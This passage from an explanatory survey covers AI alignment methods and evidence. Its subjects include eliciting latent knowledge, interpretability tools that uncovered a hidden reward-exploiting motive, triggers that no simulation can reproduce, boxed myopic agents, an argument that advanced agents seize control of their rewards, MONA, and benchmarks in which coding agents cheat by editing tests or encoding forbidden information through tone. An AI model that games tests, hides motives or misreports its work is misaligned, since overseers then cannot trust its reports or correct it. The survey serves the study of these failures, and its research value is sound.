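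For example, an engineer labels ordinary code as correct or incorrect and is always right. An AI can get a perfect score on these labels either by judging whether the code is correct or by predicting the engineer's label. The two methods give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem shows only that honesty isn't certain, not that it is unlikely. It covers training methods that don't favor any one AI over others that perform equally well. Real training does favor some, since neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. This helps if honest translation is simpler than simulating a person, and hurts if it is more complicated. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internals as well as its answers.

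In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence which rule a model learns by labeling each training example with a description of the evaluator, such as how easily it is swayed. When people later use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer, and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. When tested with a label for an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied a lot because three of the nine training runs hardly learned to use the labels.

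In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. Labels raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82% before this training.

These results suggest that a model can learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extend the pattern a little further. But the arithmetic training included examples with evaluators who rewarded honesty more than agreement, and the researchers could check every sum. Nobody could provide such examples for a theft that no available evaluator can detect.

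### Reading the model's internal activity

Other methods try to recover latent knowledge from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that trains two language models together. The first writes an English description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals, so nobody has to label the correct description.

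The researchers tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. AI agents investigating the model could discover the motive when given the descriptions, even without access to its training data. An older tool for reading activations didn't help.

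The method also found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of test problems. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

This is real progress on a version of ARC's problem, since the researchers found something in the model's activations that its outputs did not show. But success depended on which layer they used. When they trained the same tool on a later layer of the Haiku model, the descriptions included individual biases but not the motive behind them. Descriptions also include false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, one might include a king from that dynasty who isn't in the text.

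*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that rebuilding activations accurately can't show that the descriptions are true. Suppose the first model writes "stolen" whenever the diamond is safe and "safe" whenever it is stolen, and the second model reads those words in the same reversed way. The second model then rebuilds the activations perfectly, but every person who reads the descriptions reaches the wrong conclusion about the diamond.

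Denamganaï also measured how useful the descriptions are on two smaller open models. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from false accounts that differed in one or two claims. With the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, where 0% is its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. When it could read the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying the conversation, so they conveyed the topic but lost most of the details.

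A harder test was to determine whether a hint in a question had caused the model's answer, which no one could tell from the conversation alone. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, which the researcher obtained by rerunning the model without the hint. The vault's owner has no similar way to find out which undetectable thefts happened.

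An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, which makes it closer to ARC's reporter. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. The oracles did best when an auditor could list the possible words in advance and have an oracle score each one. When an oracle answered freely, its stated confidence was useless, and the best guide to its reliability was how many of 20 attempts gave the same word.

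Such methods are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made by December 2025. Both teams now focus on tools that help with current models, whereas ARC wanted a method that would work in every case.

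### Plans that wait for an event nobody can simulate

Even an accurate predictor and an honest reporter could miss some bad plans. Suppose a plan installs a new lock controller that guards the diamond until somebody types the two prime factors of RSA-2048, then opens the vault. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Anyone can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but suppose the vault's designers have no way to find them.

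The designers' simulation can include a keypad and a person typing, but it can't show anyone typing the right digits, because the simulator would have to factor the number. A longer or more detailed simulation has the same problem. If somebody elsewhere finds the factors, the designers can enter them into the simulator and watch the simulated vault open, but by then the controller is already in the real vault.

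The delivery firm could fix its simulated town by adding toddlers, and Ofria could give his digital organisms the same kinds of input in the test as in the population. The vault's designers know exactly which event their test is missing, but they can't add it. They could substitute a number whose factors they know, but a controller with the original number built in would ignore it.

If the condition appeared in readable code, a tester could delete it or make the program act as if it had been met. The argument therefore concerns plans that people can't understand, such as a controller run by a large neural network. RSA-2048 is a convenient example, but real simulators also fail to reproduce much else, including most future inventions and the behaviour of other AI systems, and any of these could serve as a trigger.

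The designers could test their safeguards by putting a dummy program in the simulation that turns hostile when it receives an agreed phrase, then sending the phrase and checking whether the safeguards stop the program. This would expose a plan that disables the safeguards, but not one that builds a separate machine outside them, because that machine activates only when it receives the factors. The designers could forbid any change to the outside world that they don't fully understand, but this would also rule out most of the plans they needed an AI for.

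A reporter could help, but only if the owner asks whether the plan leaves the vault vulnerable. Asking whether the diamond will be on the pedestal next month isn't enough, because the true answer may well be yes even for such a plan. Asking what the AI would do if the factors appeared isn't enough either, because a plan could remove the questioning procedure before then. No training example can show what happens after the factors appear, so the reporter has to answer truthfully about a kind of case that was not in its training.

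Even a weak search with no harmful aim can choose such a plan. Safeguards slow work down, so plans that bypass them may finish sooner. Building a helper program is also useful for many tasks, but the helper may have a flaw that appears only after an event nobody simulated.

Suppose 1 in 100 plans leaves the vault vulnerable in this way, and these plans always outscore the rest, like the loopholes in the earlier table of searches. Then choosing the highest-scoring of just 20 random plans leaves the vault vulnerable 18% of the time.

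This figure assumes that vulnerable plans score higher. If they score the same as other plans on average, with the same spread, selecting by score doesn't favour them, and the best of 20 is vulnerable only 1% of the time. Weak search is therefore dangerous if vulnerable plans are already common or if bypassing safeguards makes ordinary work easier. It is much less likely to find a rare and elaborate trap, because finding one would usually require some model of how the trap works.

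### The child who wants a good evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers create much of this trouble themselves. The SmartVault searches for the plan that the evaluator will rate most highly. Some possible plans will fool the evaluator, so the SmartVault is in effect searching for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that withstands such a search, and concludes that designers shouldn't build an AI that aims for a high rating.

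He compares two imaginary children, each with a mother who wants him to work hard and behave well at school. *Value-child* cares about doing those things, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike, and both mothers are pleased.

As evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near him. Evaluation-child therefore works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Since he has only ever wanted a high rating, he has no reason not to do this.

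Value-child could discover the same trick, but it wouldn't appeal to him because it involves no hard work. He uses his intelligence to work well and to avoid changes that would make him care less about working well. He isn't searching for his mother's mistakes, though his values may still turn out badly in some other way.

Turner objects to what the finished AI pursues. He accepts that designers may use ratings during training to give it a value such as hard work. He also accepts some comparison of plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't pursuing the rating itself. With so few options, any mistake in judging them will probably be small.

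He offers two reasons to blame the design. One is that simpler goals don't make the evaluator's task easier. A powerful search over real-world plans would exploit an evaluator of dog-petting or flower-planting as surely as one of human happiness. If human values caused the difficulty, the simple goals should be safer.

His other reason is that people care about one another without perfectly defining one another's interests. Turner wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, though his understanding of those standards must contain errors. If strong optimisation always magnified such errors until nothing of value remained, a far more intelligent Turner would do things his brother bitterly regretted. Turner expects he would foresee this and avoid becoming such a person.

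Turner also imagines a critic answering that evolution built people to care for relatives, and that people don't search hard enough to bring out the worst errors. He replies that evolution explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, and that a mechanism that works in people deserves study. The example shows that imperfect care can produce good behaviour at human levels of intelligence. His prediction about a vastly cleverer version of himself rests on introspection, which is much weaker evidence.

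### Whether selection by score brings the problem back

The main reply is that designers who remove the evaluator from the AI's goal still use one to choose the AI, because training keeps the changes that raise a score. Both children get the same marks when the mother judges correctly, but evaluation-child gets higher marks wherever she makes a mistake that a child can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove the corresponding result for question answering, where only an evaluation simulator can earn the highest possible reward from an evaluator with learnable errors.

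Developers also select among finished systems. Suppose a company trains 100 AIs, of which 99 resemble value-child and one resembles evaluation-child, and releases the one that its testers rate highest. If the testers have a weakness that only the AI resembling evaluation-child exploits, the company releases that AI when it should have rejected it.

A third kind of selection can happen inside value-child. He has to predict which plans will involve hard work, and some of his predictions will be too favourable. If he compares a billion plans and picks the one with the most predicted work, he suffers from Goodhart's curse, with his own judgement as the proxy. Turner agrees that this would go badly, but says a sensible agent knows this and doesn't choose plans that way.

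Christiano and colleagues considered the option of not building AIs that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. They worry that such AIs may be very effective, in which case somebody will probably build them despite the risk. A cautious value-child therefore has to be nearly as useful as a system that searches without restraint, or developers will be tempted to use the unrestrained system.

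To make his case, Turner would need a training method that reliably produces something like value-child in a system clever enough to exploit its evaluators. He would also have to show that the system can do difficult work without searching so widely that its own errors determine the result. Human upbringing suggests that such a training method is possible, but AI training differs from upbringing in that it selects among millions of slightly different models by their scores.

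His critics would have to show that ordinary training tends to produce evaluation-child, not just that it can. The theorem about learnable mistakes applies to an AI that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances, and a real system may settle on honest values well before it reaches that point. Anthropic's altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 is close to a deliberately built evaluation-child. It shows that a language model can have such a motive and hide it. But Anthropic taught it the evaluator's supposed biases and trained it to exploit them, so it provides little evidence about how often the motive arises without such training.

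An experiment could address part of the disagreement. Researchers would train several models with an evaluator that contained mistakes they had planted, without telling the models about them. They would then see how many models learned to exploit these mistakes, and whether those models also exploited mistakes that had never appeared in training. A model that exploited only the planted mistakes would have learned some bad habits, while one that looked for new mistakes would be behaving like evaluation-child.

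## An AI adviser sealed in a room and rewarded only there

Turner's remedy was an AI that doesn't care how its evaluator rates it. Another approach is to let the AI pursue a high rating but try to ensure that nothing it does outside its box can raise that rating. The AI would then have no reason to leave the box, even if it knew how.

### An AI that only answers questions

The simplest boxed adviser is an *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle and concludes that even this narrow design is hard to make safe. The difficulties include securing it physically, choosing questions that are safe to ask, and preventing it from manipulating the people who talk to it.

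The oracle can affect the world through its answers even while it stays in the box. Suppose doctors ask for a cancer treatment and the oracle prints the recipe for a drug. Chemists make the drug and patients take it. If the drug has a hidden effect, that effect reaches the patients even though the oracle has no robot or network connection. Once the computer is isolated, the oracle can act only by influencing people. Whether it has a reason to misuse that influence depends on whether it gains anything from what people do later.

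### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a design that removes this gain. They call it Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, and it works as follows:

1. An operator enters a sealed room that contains the AI's computer, and the door locks.
2. The AI prints some text. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, which together make up an *episode*.
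3. The AI chooses its text to maximise its total reward for the current episode and no other.
4. To leave, the operator presses a button. If any steps remain, the AI receives a reward of 0 for each of them before the door opens.
5. A new episode begins only when an operator starts one, and the door locks again.

While the door is closed, no information can leave the room, so the AI can't affect anything outside. After the door opens, the AI's advice can affect the world through the operator, but by then every reward for the episode is fixed. A plan to take over a factory would therefore add nothing to the AI's total reward, even if it were certain to succeed.

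The design needs both the sealed room and the short horizon. Without the room, the AI could act on the outside world during the episode, for example by paying someone to seize the reward controls. If its horizon were longer, it could use the operator to secure rewards that arrive later.

Suppose honest advice earns 8 points in the room. Rigged advice, which includes an instruction that the operator will carry out after leaving, earns 6 because it is slightly less useful. The AI's owners then add a bonus, which they award a month later if their records show that the advice worked. Honest advice has a 60% chance of earning the bonus, while rigged advice has a 95% chance because the instruction leads somebody to falsify the records.

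| Late bonus | Honest advice | Rigged advice | Advice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | Honest |
| 5 points | 11 | 10.75 | Honest |
| 10 points | 14 | 15.5 | Rigged |
| 10 points, but the AI doesn't count it | 8 | 6 | Honest |

Rigged advice becomes the better choice for the AI once the bonus exceeds about 5.7 points. The owners had a good reason to offer the bonus, since a month of results is a better measure of the advice than an operator's first impression. But rewarding the AI for those results also gives it a reason to act outside the room.

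### What the AI has to believe

The AI will ignore plans that involve the outside world only if it believes they are useless, and BoMAI has to learn this from experience. It starts with a very large set of world models, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. It updates the probability of each model as evidence arrives and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the AI's actions instead, more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement approaches zero and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

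Two models can fit everything that has happened so far but define the reward differently. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Their predictions differ only if someone alters the memory after the operator leaves. An AI that planned with the stored-number model might persuade the operator to start a process that eventually changes the memory. For this AI, the altered number would work like the late bonus in the table.

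The proposed solution makes the AI favour models that use little memory during an episode. Every additional unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model has to compute what happens in the room during the episode, but it can compute what happened elsewhere after the episode ends, when extra memory is not penalised. If outside events affect the current episode's reward in a model, it has to compute those events during the episode too, which should take more memory.

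Suppose the stored-number model needs three more units of memory than the operator model. The penalty then makes the stored-number model 8 times less likely at the start if β is one half, and 1,000 times less likely if β is one tenth. If the two models fit the evidence equally well, experience doesn't change their relative probability. But the stored-number model might also have an advantage, such as being a shorter program, that makes it 100 times more likely. In that case, the AI would still prefer the stored-number model with β at one half, but would prefer the operator model with β at one tenth.

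Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model. This probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The AI gives the true model of the world some probability at the start.
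- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true model.
- Nobody tampers with the computer that runs the AI.

The assumption about memory is the least certain, because a crude rule about the outside world might need very little of it. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten neural networks that did well in simulated control tasks. Networks for the simplest tasks, with two or three state variables, had at most 20 units in their widest layer, while those for tasks with 24 variables had 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments need more memory. But the researchers didn't compare a model of the room with a model of the same room plus the outside world, and they don't present the evidence as conclusive.

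The theorem also doesn't establish how long the AI takes to become safe. Until then it could plan with a dangerous model, and one such episode might do serious harm. Reducing β strengthens the eventual guarantee but can delay learning, because the AI needs more evidence before it prefers the true model to a less accurate one that uses less memory. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would learn early that its rewards stop when the door opens. It would probably know this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still contains only informal arguments about this period.

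Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The room is more practical. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around each inner layer and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's, and that a large company could afford to build the room.

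### Problems that remain inside the room

The operator's reward is still a proxy. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. For example, a team could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. The chance to try again is less reassuring if the proposal is a drug that harms patients before anyone discovers the flaw. BoMAI has no incentive either to harm patients or to protect them.

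The AI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator enters a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can prevent the AI from carrying out any such threat by avoiding actions outside the room that it could exploit. This works if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions to avoid.

### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward

BoMAI is meant as an exception to a general tendency. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would try to take control of those rewards. Suppose an operator enters a high number whenever the agent's work is satisfactory. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

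1. The agent considers several explanations of what causes its reward.
2. Its experience fits both the explanation that its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction and the explanation that it depends on the number reaching the computer.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation that people intended.
4. It can cheaply test which explanation is right.
5. Some action available to the agent would give it control of the number.
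6. If people try to stop it, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat them, provided that winning is possible.

To test this, the agent could arrange for the computer to receive a high number while the operator is dissatisfied. The resulting high reward would support the explanation based on the number. No observation can count against that explanation, because the agent always receives the reward that was sent. The agent then has a reason to control the number permanently and to prevent people from taking back control. An essay in The Decoder by the same researchers concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

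*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a similar argument that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the same year. Their agent can use a "delusion box" to change what it observes. It receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box and a lower average reward without it, so a reward-maximising agent uses the box.

One objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Reward changes an agent during training, but the agent may end up caring about something else, like Turner's value-child, who cares about hard work. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, yet many people use contraception. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's first author, covers both points. In a forum comment, Cohen replies that sufficiently advanced agents will probably need to test rival explanations of what leads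 to reward, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. For example, an agent may have to work out from rewards alone which of several unfamiliar puzzles its operator wants solved. An agent might therefore need to predict its reward, but it wouldn't necessarily want the reward for its own sake.

Critics can also question the third premise, because a language model has read a great deal about what people want and might favour the intended explanation from the start. However, *Reward button alignment* points out that pressing a reward button is conspicuous and comes immediately before every reward. An agent could learn to want the button press more easily than something abstract, such as being helpful.

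The fifth premise fails when the agent's actions are limited enough. A program that can only choose chess moves cannot reach its reward controls. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* acknowledges this exception but notes that internet access could give an advanced agent many complex actions. BoMAI limits both the agent's means and which rewards count. This removes the benefit of controlling future rewards, but the agent can still try to make the operator enter a higher number before the door opens. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list short-sightedness among the possible solutions, along with quantilisation and imitation of people, and raise concerns about all of them.

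### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

BoMAI needs a sealed room because it plans for a whole episode. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a Google DeepMind method presented by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), shortens the horizon to a single step and can train existing language models.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action if it increases the total of all rewards from that step to the end of the task. With MONA, an action at step *i* is judged only by:

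immediate reward at step *i* + overseer's approval at step *i*

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests, or 1.0 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the total, 1.5 or 1.9, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards that choice with only the 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

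The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one action. In the programming task, for instance, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

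### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods in each. The agent in the first, the programming task, was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

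In the second task, the same model processed invented loan applications. For each one, it wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made nationality predict the rewarded decision perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

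The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

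The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a different result from a small training run, where a comparison run suggested that a penalty on written reasoning did reduce open mentions of shortcuts.

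The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small simulated grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for each box in the hole, so it can earn two points by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to do this. Even an agent that already blocked the camera every time learned to push in only one box after training with MONA.

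Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but neither ordinary training nor MONA did, so the task couldn't show whether MONA helps.

### When approval depends on results

The benefit disappears if the overseer approves actions based on their results. In a variation of the loan task, a separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and approval of the agent's work depended on whether that decision was right. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. Each action still counted only once, but its reward now included what happened at the next step.

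If an overseer lets an agent finish its task in a perfect simulator and approves actions that end well there, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A less accurate simulator at least gives the agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help with the overseer's own plan, but this also rules out more good ideas than the other approaches do.

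### The cost in performance

MONA rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand, along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved that move. In theory, MONA doesn't reduce performance if the overseer has perfect foresight. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from that point on, the agent earns at least as much of the original reward as that expert would.

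An agent that looks a few steps ahead can do worse than one that considers only the next step or the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step choice between two paths, with total rewards of 91 and −91. If the good path's rewards are 1, −10 and 100, and the bad path's are −1, 10 and −100, an agent that considers all three steps takes the good path. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad path, but one that considers a single step compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path. Tightening a restriction can therefore do harm at first and help later, as happened when the delivery firm barred its robots from main roads and then cut the network connection. However, the three-step example concerns lost reward rather than loopholes, and in Camera Dropbox shorter horizons generally meant less hacking.

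When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025, they thought existing systems probably didn't need it, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has since compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found much more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning. This strengthens the case for changing what such training rewards, although the benchmark did not test MONA.

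### Learning the overseer's approval

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's approval came from a calculation of the intended behaviour. Real tasks have no such calculation, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful labelling. Every reward designers add also gives the agent something new to exploit.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. One simple model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares the best result with figures from data the original team released.

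| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent neither hacked nor completed the task in about 88% of attempts. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole may also be unable to block the camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent could learn to do the task properly or to exploit the learned approval.

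## Tests that cannot be passed by the permitted means

In the delivery example, a restriction backfired when it made honest work worth less than a break-in. In the extreme case, a task cannot be completed honestly. Since 2025, researchers have given such tasks to language-model agents and counted how often they cheat. Most of the cheating stayed inside the tests, but in July 2026 two security tests led agents to act on the open internet.

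### Unit tests that contradict the specification

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value. Correct code normally passes, but in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests so that it fails. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test expects it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so nobody has to judge whether it passed honestly.

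The tasks came from two existing collections, one of 103 short programming problems and the other of 349 repairs to real software. Each task had two impossible versions. In the one-off version, one expected value in the tests was wrong. In the conflicting version, the tests required two different results for the same input.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if one was flawed. On the software repairs, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was generally rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

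The researchers then changed one feature of the test at a time. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting versions.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
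| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

These comparisons isolate the effect of each change, because the tasks and models stayed the same. The option to stop is the most informative change, because it left every way of cheating available and only added an honest way to finish. It cut cheating by at least three-quarters for both OpenAI models, but by much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

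Limiting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without hurting performance on the original tasks. This worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Other models could still write code to produce the wrong value that the tests expected. On the software repair tasks, agents with more tools solved more of the original tasks but also cheated more on the impossible ones.

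However, Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheating. Hiding the tests makes cheating hard to complete, so the low rate doesn't show that agents stopped trying. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) recorded attempts instead, using 20 hard software repairs in a sandbox with the answers removed. Nearly every model still searched for an answer to copy. The agents typically began honestly and started searching when their work stalled, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Hard tasks may differ from easy ones in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that difficulty caused the attempts.

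In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two results are compatible. An impossible task offers no chance of honest success, whatever its original difficulty, but that difficulty still affects how much of the software an agent has to understand before it can cheat.

### Newer models and unclear instructions

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested seven newer models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, and each model made 120 attempts.

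| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

Sonnet's result of zero depends on the tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet passed 21.7% of a set of impossible short problems from *ImpossibleBench*, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

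Models' statements about cheating were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical work dilemmas, but cheated on most of the programming tasks.

Ozer and Nti initially told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They later added a short statement that the specification took priority, and that it was acceptable to leave the bad test failing and report the conflict. With this statement, agents cheated in 0 of 280 attempts. The five models that had cheated before the change had done so in 88% of the matching attempts.

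The tests and tools were the same, so the added wording caused the change. That wording settled which instruction mattered more and also gave the agent an acceptable way to finish, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, much of the original cheating depended on how the models interpreted conflicting instructions.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to impossible tasks in general. An agent that sees an obviously broken test may not know what its user expects, and may repair the test and say so. Kimi K3 did something like this in the previous experiment, clearly explaining the conflict in 70 of the 83 attempts in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

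*CheatBench* uses hard tasks that appear solvable, in settings where a person would understand that the work should be their own, such as a job interview. Each environment also offers a way to cheat, such as a file with a reference answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, so agents can cheat even without contradictory instructions. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

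These rates come from tasks designed to tempt models to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rates of unearned passes mostly between 0% and 8% on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 4 unearned passes in 48 on one benchmark and none in 78 on another. Its 86% on contradictory tests is much higher, but the studies used different tasks, instructions and ways of identifying cheating, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of making a test impossible to pass by the permitted means.

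Misunderstood instructions don't fully explain why models cheat. *Why do models task game*, a study from August 2026, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability to catch mistakes. An agent that had merely misread its instructions would have no reason to cheat less under closer oversight. Several models also kept working after being told that no further work was needed.

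### An impossible quiz under surveillance

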